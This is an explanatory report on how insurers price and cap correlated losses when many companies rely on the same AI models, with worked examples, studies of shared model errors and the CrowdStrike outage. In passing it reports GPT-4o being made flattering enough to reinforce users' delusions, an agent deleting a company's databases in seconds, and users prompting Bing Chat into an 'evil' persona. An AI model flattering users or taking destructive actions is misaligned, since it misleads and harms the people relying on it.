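The example makes two pessimistic assumptions. It treats the AI portfolio as a separate company, but a reinsurer that already holds capital against hurricanes can use some of that capital for AI, because large losses from the two seldom fall in the same year. The 60% share is also high for a single provider, since Trout and colleagues estimate that the three largest together have just over 80% of deployments. If the event hit 30% of policies, the 1-in-200-year loss would be about $3 billion and the capital would still cost roughly $235,000 a policy, more than 30 times the cost for independent policies.

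*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* gives a general formula for the same effect. Let q be the yearly chance of a common shock, and let E[Y_sys] and E[Y_id] be the average loss per policy in years with and without one. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss approaches

q(1 − q)(E[Y_sys] − E[Y_id])².

If q = 0.8% and losses are $6 million a policy in a shock year and about $52,000 in other years, the standard deviation is $530,000, as in the first table. The formula does not include the number of policies. An insurer can reduce this part of its risk only by making shocks rarer or less costly, or by covering fewer customers exposed to the same shock.

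### Where shared failures come from

Trout and colleagues sort the sources of accumulation risk for AI agents into single points of failure, outside triggers that hit many separate systems, and interactions among agents.

| Source | Type | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies | Single point of failure | Three companies provide roughly 60% of cloud computing |
| Widely used applications and tools | Single point of failure | Researchers found a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce agents that could leak customer data |
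| Foundation model providers | Single point of failure | Three providers account for over 80% of deployments |
| Changes in the law | Outside trigger | Shifts in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s |
| Weaknesses common to the technology | Outside trigger | Researchers have demonstrated attacks that work on many models, but none has caused a major loss |
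| Interactions among agents | Systemic | Small anomalies in experiments and on public websites |

Choosing a different provider protects a company against only some of these risks. If an appeals court ruled that companies are strictly liable for their agents' mistakes, every insured company with an agent would face larger claims, whichever model it used. The ruling would also apply to mistakes already made, so a software update could not fix the problem.

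Which events cause many losses at once depends on the type of contract. A court ruling that raises what companies owe doesn't change any model's error rate, so it would greatly increase losses on liability policies but barely affect performance guarantees. A sudden rise in interest rates could make lending models from a dozen vendors less accurate in the same quarter, even if the models had nothing in common except the economy they predict. That could breach the vendors' performance guarantees even if no borrower sued.

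Interactions among agents are the least understood source. Trout and colleagues give a small example from early 2023, when users of Microsoft's Bing Chat prompted it to adopt an "evil" persona and posted the results online. Bing Chat then used those posts as context for later conversations, which made the persona easier to bring out. Each conversation was fairly harmless on its own, and no one designed the loop. Similar feedback among trading algorithms has caused sudden market crashes, and companies increasingly let agents buy, sell and negotiate with other companies' agents. Trout and colleagues expect no more than 50 people in the world study such failures full-time.

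A new model can also raise everyone's losses even if it never fails. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. If criminals had a model like that, even companies that use no AI would be more likely to make cyber claims.

### A flattering update and a government order

In 2025, OpenAI caused a provider event through a deliberate update, though it did not intend the result. According to Trout and colleagues, it knowingly made its GPT-4o model more flattering and agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because many users found the model sycophantic. For example, the model reinforced some users' delusions. It never went offline, so a policy triggered by outages would have paid nothing.

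An annual performance trigger might not have paid either. In the earlier example, a company's contract guarantees an error rate of at most 1% over the year. If its model's normal error rate is 0.8%, one bad week would breach the guarantee only if that week's rate exceeded about 11%. But if an update raised the rate to 1.4% for a whole year, the contract would pay $200,000. An insurer with 1,000 such contracts on the same model would then owe $200 million because of one decision at a company it doesn't insure.

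Companies can guard against sudden updates by keeping their applications on a fixed version of a model. This works until the provider retires that version, which may again affect many companies at once.

The following year, a United States government order caused a provider event. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, as Lawfare recounted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Because the withdrawal didn't depend on a technical fault, an insurer could have tested both models thoroughly without learning anything about the chance of losing them for 19 days.

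The payout for such a withdrawal depends heavily on the policy's wording. A performance guarantee might pay nothing, because a model that gives no answers makes no errors. If cloud outage cover of the kind described earlier treated the withdrawal as an outage, it would pay $20,000 an hour after the first two hours, or about $9.1 million per customer before any limit. Most customers' actual losses were probably far smaller, since they could switch to Anthropic's other models or to a competitor. An insurer that had left "outage" undefined could therefore have owed very large sums for a fairly mild disruption.

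### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Spreading customers across providers helps only if their models fail at different times and in different ways. Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen questioned this assumption in *The AI resilience challenge*, a report published on November 23, 2026. As Cueto (2026) explains in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, the report distinguishes concentration from correlation. Concentration means that companies rely on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption affects them all. Correlation means that systems with no provider in common fail alike because they share data, architecture or decision logic. Correlated failures could go unnoticed until unrelated companies faced similar complaints and lawsuits.

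The report sorts AI risks into four zones according to how well people understand them and how widely losses could spread. The first zone contains limited, understandable losses, which existing insurance can in principle cover. The other three contain risks with identifiable causes that hit many companies, errors that are hard to explain or attribute to anyone, and systemic risks whose causes and size nobody can determine in advance. A risk can change zones as companies adopt more AI or get better at recovering from failures.

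The report's evidence is expert opinion. The researchers interviewed 50 people between July and September, 36 of them Zurich executives. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out that they did not measure how often systemic failures happen or what they cost. Their main example of a shared dependency, the faulty security update that disabled about 8.5 million devices in 2024, did not involve AI.

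Direct tests of language models support the concern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. For each pair of models, the study measured how often they chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

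| Leaderboard | Agreement expected from random guessing | Average agreement found | Pairs above the random rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 12.7% | 42.3% | 100% |
| HELM | 33.3% | 60% | 97.5% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. Agreement on wrong answers also rose with accuracy, by about 5 points on Hugging Face and 13.5 on HELM when both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average. This is a problem for insurers because businesses prefer accurate models. Two customers that each pick the best model from a different company may end up with systems that make much the same mistakes.

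On HELM, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. An insurer that classified customers by the brand of their model would have counted the two models as separate risks.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real résumés and job descriptions. Each employer ranked the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When each employer instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If those applicants had grounds to sue, their claims could reach the insurers of all 20 employers.

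These results do not give insurers a value of ρ. Agreement between two wrong answers shows that models fail in the same way, but the correlation of losses also depends on how often they fail together and what each failure costs. Part of the agreement may also come from the questions. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested got the same 160 of about 12,000 questions wrong. If their errors were independent, the expected number of questions that all 37 missed would be about 0.02, even if each model missed 70% of the test. But the models sometimes agreed because the test was flawed and their "wrong" answer was better than the official one.

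Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a different method that takes into account the probabilities models assign to each answer. More recent work examines how shared mistakes affect panels of models that check or vote on answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites one such paper, *Nine judges, two effective votes*, whose title states its result. By the formula given earlier, nine equally correlated judges are worth two independent ones when ρ is about 0.44. Insurance losses may be correlated to a different degree than judges' errors, but at that value a pool of any size would be no steadier than two or three independent policies.

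The same error can still cost companies different amounts. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) considers insurers that read satellite images with a shared model, which might misjudge one type of building in all their portfolios. The effect on each insurer would depend on which buildings it covers and how it has adapted the model. Buying the tool from several vendors would not help if they all built on the same foundation model. To come closer to measuring ρ, the paper proposes running the same portfolios and storms through one shared model and then through separately trained ones, and comparing how strongly the errors correlate in each case.

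### Shared models and the tests of insurability

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers may be able to absorb a very large AI loss at one company. He said they cannot readily price a provider's mistake that creates "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" for many customers, as Leung and colleagues report. In the example above, a full loss at one customer costs $10 million, a tenth of the insurer's expected yearly claims, while the provider event costs about 60 years' worth of expected claims. Kalinich and two Aon colleagues also co-wrote the paper by Trout and colleagues, so his warning and the paper's are not fully independent.

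One event can also lead to claims under several kinds of policy. *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers*, published by Risk & Insurance, describes a report warning that a single AI failure could cause losses for thousands of customers and in multiple lines of insurance at once. The same faulty update might lead to an errors and omissions claim against a software vendor, a discrimination claim against its client and a shareholder suit against the client's directors. An insurer that tracks only its AI policies would miss the last two.

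Leung and colleagues conclude that shared foundation models fail on independence, maximum loss and premium. In the example, the lack of independence leads to the other two failures. Each policy has a limit of $10 million, but the insurer's plausible worst loss rises in proportion to the number of policies sold, from $6 billion to $60 billion. Holding capital against that loss raises the premium to more than five times the expected claims. In a survey by the Geneva Association, more than two-thirds of businesses were willing to pay at least 10% more in premiums for cover against AI risks. That increase is relative to premiums rather than expected losses, but the survey gives little reason to think many would pay $572,000 to insure an expected loss of $100,000.

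A fourth criterion, assessability, also looks doubtful. Suppose the provider event has a yearly chance of 0.4% instead of 0.8%, and unrelated claims rise enough to keep the expected loss at $100 million. The event is now rarer than once in 200 years, so the 1-in-200-year loss drops from $6 billion to about $170 million. By that standard, the insurer needs less capital than if its policies were fully independent, even though it could still lose $6 billion. No existing data could distinguish a 0.4% chance from a 0.8% one. Insurers also don't know what share of their customers depends on each provider, because nobody systematically tracks it, as Trout and colleagues note.

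Trout and colleagues are more hopeful about estimating rare events. They point out that by the 1970s insurers had estimated the risk of nuclear accidents with remarkable accuracy despite very little data, which they attribute partly to engineers inspecting each plant. An insurer of AI users can inspect those users, but the failure it most fears would happen at a provider that may have no reason to allow an inspection.

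Leung and colleagues call this concentration the only new frontier of insurability they found. They consider AI-washing a familiar case of intentional wrongdoing, and they think companies should fix agents that combine private data, untrusted content and outside communication before anyone insures them. Cyber insurers have modeled failures of the big cloud companies for years, so "new" is too strong a word for outages. It fits better when a model stays online and gives thousands of companies the same bad answer.

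More accurate pricing does not by itself keep an insurer solvent. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* simulated 25,000 agent tasks for four types of customer, whose average assets at risk ranged from $2,000 for read-only users to $250,000 for financial firms. Basing prices on records of each agent's actions and the customer's exposure cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 a task, but the insurer remained insolvent unless it added a charge for extreme losses.

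The solvency rate rose from 1.7% to 23.8% with a charge equal to 30% of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, and from 4.5% to 79.8% with a charge equal to all of that average loss. Solvency here means that one period's premiums alone cover claims and administrative costs, a stricter test than real insurers face. The simulated losses are based on assumptions about severity instead of real claims, so the direction of the results is more reliable than the percentages.

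The charge also reduced demand. Insurance was worth its cost for every simulated task without the charge, but for only 51.5% of tasks with the larger charge, or 67.5% if the insurer could have risky actions reviewed or stopped before they took effect. In the simulation as described, each task fails according to its own probability, so a provider event would make these figures worse.

### Reasons to expect smaller losses

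Trout and colleagues give several reasons why a provider event might hurt fewer customers than the provider's market share implies. One is that most application developers keep a backup ready with a different provider. In the example, if 80% of the 600 affected customers had a working backup, the event would cause 120 claims instead of 600. The 1-in-200-year loss would fall to about $1.2 billion, and the cost of capital would fall to roughly $90,000 a policy, which is still more than ten times the cost for independent policies.

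Backups work better against outages than against bad answers, because a company switches only after it notices a problem. Outages are obvious, but GPT-4o's flattery lasted a week even with millions of people using it. The backup may also make the same mistake, as Kim and colleagues' results suggest. If a major provider went down, its customers would all turn to the same few competitors, which might not have the capacity to serve them. Trout and colleagues propose standard rerouting systems to spread that demand, but for now each developer makes its own arrangements.

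Providers also run several families of models, such as small fast ones and slower ones that reason at length, and these fail in different ways. A flaw in one family may therefore leave much of a provider's business unaffected. This protection is weaker against a government order, which can cover more than one model, as Anthropic's case showed, and against a failure of the computers that all the families run on.

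Fast patching may be the most underrated protection. Asbestos insurers paid claims for decades because the harm stayed hidden while companies kept selling the product. Developers rebuild much of the AI software stack every few months, so losses from a hidden flaw have less time to accumulate, and researchers have found and fixed several serious flaws before anyone exploited them at scale. But rapid updates can also deliver a new flaw to every customer at once. Fast patching also helps little when the damage is immediate, as when an agent deleted PocketOS's databases in nine seconds.

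The record of AI losses is too short to settle much about rare events. This weakens the simplest objection, which is that no large correlated AI loss has reached insurers yet. The title of a 2026 Allianz article, *AI Risk: Rising fast, but losses still lag behind*, sums up that view. If a provider event has a 0.8% chance each year, the chance of seeing none in the four years since ChatGPT's release is 97%. At 95% confidence, four years without one are consistent with any yearly chance up to about 50%. Companies also relied on AI much less early in that period than they do now.

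Smaller shared failures happen more often than large ones and would give insurers more data. If 50 customers reported slightly worse results in the week after the same update, their insurer could begin to estimate how strongly their losses are correlated. To notice the pattern, the insurer would have to record each customer's provider and model version.

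## What triggers and limits bound, and who bears the rest

AI policies have limits, so an insurer can decide how much it will pay when a shared model fails, even if it can't tell how often that will happen. Some people in the industry argue that these limits make even a shared failure survivable. Leung and colleagues accept part of this reasoning for drift and hallucination, but they treat the maximum loss from dependence on a few foundation models as unbounded, because the number of exposed customers is large and still growing.

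The argument has four steps:

1. Each contract has a known maximum payment.
2. The maximums add up to a finite total.
3. The insurer can hold enough capital to pay that total.
4. It therefore stays solvent even if a shared model fails.

### What the trigger does and what the limit does

The trigger determines when the insurer owes money and how much, but it usually doesn't cap the amount. Without its $5 million limit, the earlier contract that pays $50 for each excess error would cost the insurer $49.5 million if the model got all one million decisions wrong. If the customer used the model ten times as much and every decision was wrong, it would cost $495 million. Payouts for hourly outage cover also rise for as long as the outage lasts, unless the policy sets a maximum. Only a contract that pays a single fixed sum has a cap built into its trigger.

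A liability policy with a $10 million aggregate limit also has a ceiling, even without a trigger. That ceiling is less firm, because many liability policies pay lawyers' bills on top of the limit. If a provider event led to 600 lawsuits and each cost $500,000 to defend, the insurer would owe $300 million beyond its limits. Where the limit applies to each event instead of the whole year, the insurer and policyholder can also dispute how many events took place.

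The trigger's main benefit is that the insurer learns early, and with fair certainty, how much it owes. Once an annual performance contract ends and the outcomes are known, the insurer can calculate its payments from the error counts, whereas injured people may sue over the same errors for years. This speed is a drawback in a shared failure because the payments all fall due at about the same time. An insurer facing $6 billion of lawsuits would probably pay over several years and could raise money in the meantime, but it might have only weeks to make $6 billion of triggered payments.

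### From a finite total to a solvent insurer

The 1,000 policies in the earlier example each have a limit of $10 million, so together they can cost the insurer at most $10 billion. Any insurer that sets limits has such a maximum, and this one rises by $10 million with every policy the insurer sells.

At the 8% return used earlier, capital for the full $10 billion would cost about $792,000 a policy each year. Expected claims add $100,000, so the customer would pay nearly $900,000 a year for a policy that pays at most $10 million. If the insurer held only enough for its 1-in-200-year loss of about $6 billion and the event hit 800 customers instead of 600, it would be about $2 billion short, even though no policy paid more than its limit. An insurer that limits each policy therefore still has to estimate how many customers one provider's failure would reach.

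Reinsurance can supply part of the capital, but a reinsurer that spread its business over 20 insurers in ten countries might still face claims from all 20 caused by the same model. Gallagher Re has warned of such simultaneous losses, as Bolivar reported in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*.

### A $500 million cap

The insurer can greatly reduce its losses in bad years by capping what it pays for any one provider event. With a $500 million cap, it would pay $500 million in a year with an event, plus about $50 million for unrelated claims. If the event costs each of its 600 customers $10 million, or $6 billion in total, each would receive about $833,000, roughly 8% of its claim. The customers would bear the other $5.5 billion, since the cap doesn't reduce the total loss.

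| | No cap | $500 million cap |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer's 1-in-200-year loss | About $6 billion | About $550 million |
| Expected claims per policy | $100,000 | $56,000 |
| Yearly cost of capital per policy | $472,000 | $40,000 |
| Premium before running costs | $572,000 | $96,000 |
| Payment to each customer hit by the event | $10 million | $833,000 |

Customers may still prefer the capped policy. Each gives up cover worth an expected $44,000 a year and saves $476,000 in premium, because the capital behind the last $5.5 billion of cover costs far more than the expected claims on it. A large company might accept a 0.48% yearly chance of losing $9.2 million for that saving.

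A small vendor probably couldn't, because if it had guaranteed its model's performance, it would still owe its customers the other 92%, which could bankrupt it. Its customers would then bear the loss despite holding an insured guarantee. They could expect little from the model's provider either. Leung and colleagues note that providers won't accept open-ended liability for everything that others build on their models, and the indemnities they do offer mainly cover intellectual property.

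A shared cap also slows payment, because the insurer can't calculate anyone's share until it knows the total claims. If it paid claims in order of arrival, the first 50 customers would get $10 million each and the other 550 would get nothing. Writing a sublimit of $833,000 for provider events into each policy avoids both problems, but leaves the insurer with the risk that an event hits more customers than expected.

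| Customers hit | Insurer pays under the shared cap | Each customer receives | Insurer pays under the sublimit | Each customer receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $500 million | $1.67 million | $250 million | $833,000 |
| 600 | $500 million | $833,000 | $500 million | $833,000 |
| 900 | $500 million | $556,000 | $750 million | $833,000 |

### Limits, volume pricing and reporting

Trout and colleagues say that insurers now control accumulation with two "blunt (but effective) instruments", exclusions and policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars. A low limit keeps any one customer from ruining an insurer, but the insurer's total exposure still grows with each policy it sells. A thousand policies of $10 million carry the same maximum loss as a hundred of $100 million. Low limits also leave the largest companies with too little cover, since Trout and colleagues expect them to want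 10 to 100 times as much.

Munich Re seems to have finer controls for aiSure. Leung and colleagues, who worked from public materials, not contracts, describe a limit for each guarantee, premiums based on volume, and regular reporting. The limits cap the insurer's exposure to each of the vendor's customers. If those customers triple their use of the model, the vendor pays a higher premium for the added errors, but basing premiums on volume doesn't by itself cover the chance that many vendors fail together. Regular reporting lets the insurer notice a cluster of underperforming models early.

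Early notice matters because AI is "systematic", as Munich Re puts it, and keeps making the same mistakes until someone finds and corrects them. Suppose a fault raises the error rate to 11% under the $50-an-error contract, with errors measured monthly. Each month of the fault costs the insurer about $417,000 per customer, or $417 million if 1,000 customers use the same model. With monthly reports, the insurer might lose that much before it learns of the fault. With quarterly reports, it could lose $1.25 billion.

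Reports help only if vendors learn quickly which answers were wrong, and they often don't for loans or battery estimates. Munich Re can also pause cover when it expects a foundation model to get worse. A pause, like a cap, leaves the later losses with the vendor and its customers.

Munich Re advertises aiSure's "low coverage thresholds", which work against these controls. Low thresholds presumably mean that payment starts soon after performance slips, so a mild fault in a shared model could breach many guarantees at once.

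Michael Berger of Munich Re told Reinsurance News that accumulation risk is greatest when different companies use one model for similar purposes. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), who work for Munich Re and the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler, used real data to simulate errors in several models at once. They found correlated errors throughout, with the largest combined risks where models shared algorithms, training data or a foundation model. An insurer could use such measurements to limit the guarantees it writes on each foundation model, as property insurers limit the houses they cover on one stretch of coast.

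### Excluding provider events

Some insurers exclude provider events altogether, and Trout and colleagues recommend this for now. Their proposal would exclude hallucinations, outages and systemic defects in the underlying model. They write as if insurers already exclude large provider outages, but in June Leung and colleagues still listed provider-event exclusions as something to watch for over the next 12 to 24 months, so these exclusions may not yet be common.

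Excluding all faults that originate in the foundation model could remove most of what the customer is buying. When an AI customer service agent invents a refund policy, the error usually starts in that model. Insurance that covers hallucinations but excludes upstream ones might pay only when the vendor had configured something badly. The insurer could instead exclude only faults that affect, say, 50 or more customers, but a customer would then have to find out how many others had the same problem to know whether it was covered.

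Insurers would also struggle to enforce the exclusion. Trout and colleagues say that without proper technical logs it is often impossible to tell a foundation model's hallucination from a vendor's configuration error. The exclusion would then "simply shift uncertainty from the policy form into the claims process". Joani Green of the security firm S-RM says of AI claims generally that ordinary logs may not be enough to reconstruct an incident involving prompts, outputs or an agent's actions (Hinton 2026, *One AI Failure, Four Policies*).

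Courts generally read exclusions narrowly, and an insurer may have to defend a whole lawsuit even if only some of the allegations concern AI, as ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands* explains. Customers may therefore win doubtful cases, leaving the insurer to pay much of a loss it thought it had excluded.

### What counts as one event

A cap per event requires a definition of an event. Trout and colleagues recall that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. Policies often have aggregation clauses, which combine claims arising from "related, repeated or continuing acts" into a single loss. The traditional tests for grouping losses are how close they were in time and how close they were in place. Neither test suits software, which can fail in many places at once and keep failing for weeks.

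Suppose a provider releases a model version that misreads some dates. Three weeks later, it issues a new version that corrects most of the errors, and three weeks after that it corrects the rest. Over the six weeks, 600 customers lose $6 billion, spread evenly over time. What the insurer pays under its $500 million cap depends on how the policy defines an event:

| Definition of one event | Number of events | Insurer pays | Share of losses paid |
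|---|---|---|---|
| All losses from the same underlying fault | 1 | $500 million | 8% |
| All losses from one model version | 2 | $1 billion | 17% |
| All losses within 72 hours | 14 | $6 billion | 100% |

Reinsurance contracts for storms often use a 72-hour window. Here the losses in each window total about $430 million, so the cap never applies.

Defining an event by its underlying fault protects the insurer best, but someone has to prove that hundreds of failures had the same cause. The provider may be the only one who knows the cause, and it has reason to say little while customers are threatening to sue. Customers also run different versions, write their own instructions and retrain models on their own data, so the failures may not look alike. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies name the unifying factor, for example by stating whether similar hallucinations from one bad dataset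 count as a single loss. That would settle only the cases in which someone can trace the errors to a dataset.

Whether an insurer wants losses counted as one event or many depends on the clause. If the policy caps the payout per event, the insurer wants one event and its customers want many. If the policy has a deductible per event, the insurer wants the losses split into many events, each too small to exceed the deductible. It may also prefer a single event if its reinsurance pays only once the losses from one event pass a high threshold.

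A single yearly cap on all provider events makes the number of events irrelevant. Customers then have little or no cover for a second event in the same year, and the insurer must still distinguish provider events from ordinary errors.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

These tools had a partial test on July 19, 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers. The fault had nothing to do with AI, but one supplier's mistake disrupted companies around the world within hours. CrowdStrike had nearly 24,000 business customers, including almost 60% of the Fortune 500, according to Fortune (2024).

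Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft. Losses averaged $44 million per company, from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. Parametrix expected cyber insurance to cover no more than 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion, or $540 million to $1.08 billion, because many companies had large deductibles and low policy limits.

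Estimates for the wider insurance market were similar. In *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024), the broker Guy Carpenter expected insured losses of $300 million to $1 billion, and the risk modeler CyberCube expected $400 million to $1.5 billion. Verisk's Property Claim Services unit (PCS), which tracks catastrophe losses, expected at least $250 million, according to Carrier Management (2024). These were all early figures, and Claims Journal (2024) warned that a final total would take a long time because cyber policies have no standard wording.

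Waiting periods did much to keep the insured loss down. Guy Carpenter puts the usual wait for business interruption cover at 4 to 12 hours, and a quick fix gave many companies the chance to recover before it ended. Guy Carpenter estimates that fewer than 1% of companies with cyber insurance felt any impact. Canadian Underwriter's *Why CrowdStrike insured losses weren't as big as expected* quotes Patrick Barbeau of the Canadian insurer Intact as saying his company had received only "a few claims". He cited waiting periods, deductibles and the high threshold for policies that pay only above another insurer's limit. Intact's ordinary business interruption cover did not apply because it requires physical damage.

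These terms limited insurers' losses and left companies to bear the rest. By Parametrix's figures, Fortune 500 companies bore at least $4.3 billion themselves. CrowdStrike said it would give customers about $60 million in credits, according to a CNN report quoted in the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. That is about 1% of the Fortune 500's estimated loss.

Later evidence suggests that the CrowdStrike outage did insurers little financial harm. About a year afterward, industry sources told Insurance Insider US that the financial impact had been negligible, though they also spoke of a "close call" (*The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on*). American cyber premiums fell 7% in 2024, to $9.14 billion, according to the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators. A loss that alarmed insurers would more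 likely have raised premiums. Claims rose almost 40%, but that figure includes every kind of cyber claim.

PCS has since designated outages at Amazon Web Services and Microsoft as cyber catastrophes. Insurers call such small catastrophes "kitty cats", and Actuarial Review points out that several in one year could add up. A cap per event doesn't limit the yearly total, because it doesn't limit the number of events.

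The CrowdStrike outage was a mild test, however. CyberCube thought it might be the largest insured loss in 20 years of cyber insurance, but expected a loss of that size every two to six years and considered it far below the extremes that insurers model. A crashed computer is also obvious at once, whereas a model that gives slightly wrong answers may run for weeks before anyone notices, so a waiting period measured in hours would barely reduce the insured loss.

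Some trigger products also shorten the waiting period, the protection that helped insurers most in 2024. AIG's cloud outage cover starts after two hours. If a provider went down for six hours, 600 ordinary policies with eight-hour waiting periods would pay nothing, while 600 policies paying $20,000 an hour after the first two hours would pay $48 million in total. That sum is modest, and customers benefit from the shorter wait, but the insurer has to rely more on its limits.

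### Silent cover outside the cap

A cap in an AI policy applies only to that policy, and the same failure can lead to claims under older ones. In an example from Jones Day (2026), a logistics platform fails and disrupts a supply chain, and a company might claim for lost business under its cyber or property policy. If one in ten of the 600 customers in the capped example also had a valid $10 million claim under an older policy from the same insurer, the insurer would owe another $600 million, which is more than the cap.

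A September report by AXA XL and S-RM lists an outage at a critical AI provider as one of four scenarios that involve different policies but, as Hinton points out, doesn't specify which policies would pay. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover as of March 2026. If that is even roughly right, caps on the new AI products limit only a small part of the possible loss.

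The CrowdStrike outage is somewhat reassuring because it hardly hurt insurers' finances, even though PCS expected claims under both policies that named cyber risk and policies that didn't, according to Artemis. Some older policies didn't pay because of requirements such as physical damage. Those requirements would protect insurers less against AI errors that lead to lawsuits, because directors-and-officers and errors-and-omissions policies don't depend on physical damage.

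Raphael Troitzsch of Boston Consulting Group thinks accumulation is "manageable if you can surface it". In Intelligent Insurer's *Insurers risk 'silent AI' without exposure visibility* (2026), he advises insurers to start with specific perils and defined limits, then widen cover as they gather data. Trout and colleagues object that claims data go out of date too quickly. Their objection applies mainly when insurers widen cover, since an insurer needs little data to offer low limits at first.

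Both agree that insurers should first find the exposure they already have. Trout and colleagues want reinsurers to require the insurers they cover to track AI exposure, and regulators to encourage or order an end to silent AI cover by a set date. An insurer could then add up what it might owe across all its policies if one provider failed, before setting a cap.

### Whether insurance makes failures rarer

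Premiums and conditions might make failures rarer, whereas caps, exclusions and waiting periods only decide who pays. Michael von Gablenz of Munich Re has described premiums as a "soft regulation" signal of a model's quality, according to a summary on the page for Munich Re's *Generating content with AI*. Insurers in other fields reward safety with lower prices. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% depending on engineers' safety reports, and that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security.

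The evidence that such incentives prevent losses is mixed. Trout and colleagues found that the best quarter of large American cyber insurers had loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) averaging 29% below the market's. They argue that accurate pricing alone can't explain the gap. But they picked the best quarter by loss ratio, so it would have beaten the market even if every difference were luck. A survey of German businesses is more informative, finding that insured companies' cyber losses rose about 70% in four years while losses across the economy rose about 250%. But companies that buy insurance may be more careful to begin with. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars are generally skeptical that cyber insurance reduces harm, partly because insurance can encourage criminals to attack.

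A customer's discount also doesn't directly affect how OpenAI or Google tests an update. But the customer can limit the damage, for instance by keeping a working backup with another provider. If 80% of the affected customers did so, as in the earlier example, they would prevent $4.8 billion of the $6 billion loss, whereas the cap prevented none of it. The premium for a policy without a cap would fall from $572,000 to roughly $150,000. A 25% discount would be far too small for a portfolio in which most customers kept tested backups.

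Caps may even weaken an insurer's interest in prevention. An insurer that could lose $6 billion has good reason to press providers for safer updates, or to fund systems that reroute demand when a provider fails. A $500 million cap cuts its possible loss to a twelfth of that, and its competitors would share the benefit of anything it funded. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to pay for such work jointly, as American insurers do for car crash tests. The customers who bear the other $5.5 billion have more to gain from prevention, but that loss is split among 600 companies, at about $9 million each.

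## Catastrophe bonds for AI risk

In the earlier example, a cap on provider events left 600 customers with $5.5 billion of losses. A catastrophe bond, like those that fund Jamaica's hurricane cover, could pay for some of those losses with money from hedge funds and other large investors outside the insurance industry.

Insurers have sold catastrophe bonds for natural disasters since the 1990s and for cyber losses since 2023. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have issued or announced one for AI risk. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, January 2026) gives a detailed proposal for bonds sponsored by AI developers themselves.

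### How a catastrophe bond works

The sponsor is the organization that wants protection, usually an insurer, a reinsurer or a government. A typical bond works like this:

1. The sponsor arranges a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for this purpose. Allianz, for example, used an Irish company called Blue Sky Re for a bond on European windstorms.
2. The company sells notes to investors and keeps their money, the principal, in a trust that holds safe assets.
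3. The sponsor pays the company a yearly premium, called the spread when stated as a percentage of the principal. Investors receive a coupon made up of the spread and the interest on the safe assets.
4. If an event meets the trigger, the company pays some or all of the principal to the sponsor, and the investors lose that amount.
5. If the term ends without such an event, the investors get their principal back.

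Investors compare the spread with the expected loss, the average share of the principal that a risk model predicts they will lose each year. If a $100 million bond has a 1% chance each year of losing all its principal and another 1% chance of losing half, its expected loss is 1.5%. At a spread of 9%, the sponsor pays $9 million a year for cover that pays out an average of $1.5 million a year. The ratio of the spread to the expected loss, here 6, is the bond's multiple.

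The largest cyber catastrophe bond so far raised $300 million for the insurer Beazley in December 2025. Its three classes of notes each cover a share of a different layer of Beazley's losses from one cyber event. The table uses the terms in Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* (2025).

| Class | Principal | Layer of Beazley's loss | Yearly chance of any loss to investors | Expected loss | Spread | Multiple |
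|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $140 million | $1 billion to $1.4 billion | 0.98% | 0.82% | 7% | 8.5 |
| B | $100 million | $600 million to $1 billion | 1.81% | 1.31% | 9% | 6.9 |
| C | $60 million | $500 million to $600 million | 2.33% | 2.05% | 10.5% | 5.1 |

If one event cost Beazley $1.2 billion, investors in classes B and C would lose all their principal and those in class A would lose half, so Beazley would receive $230 million. Beazley would receive nothing if the event cost $450 million. It pays about $25 million a year for this cover, compared with expected payouts of about $3.7 million.

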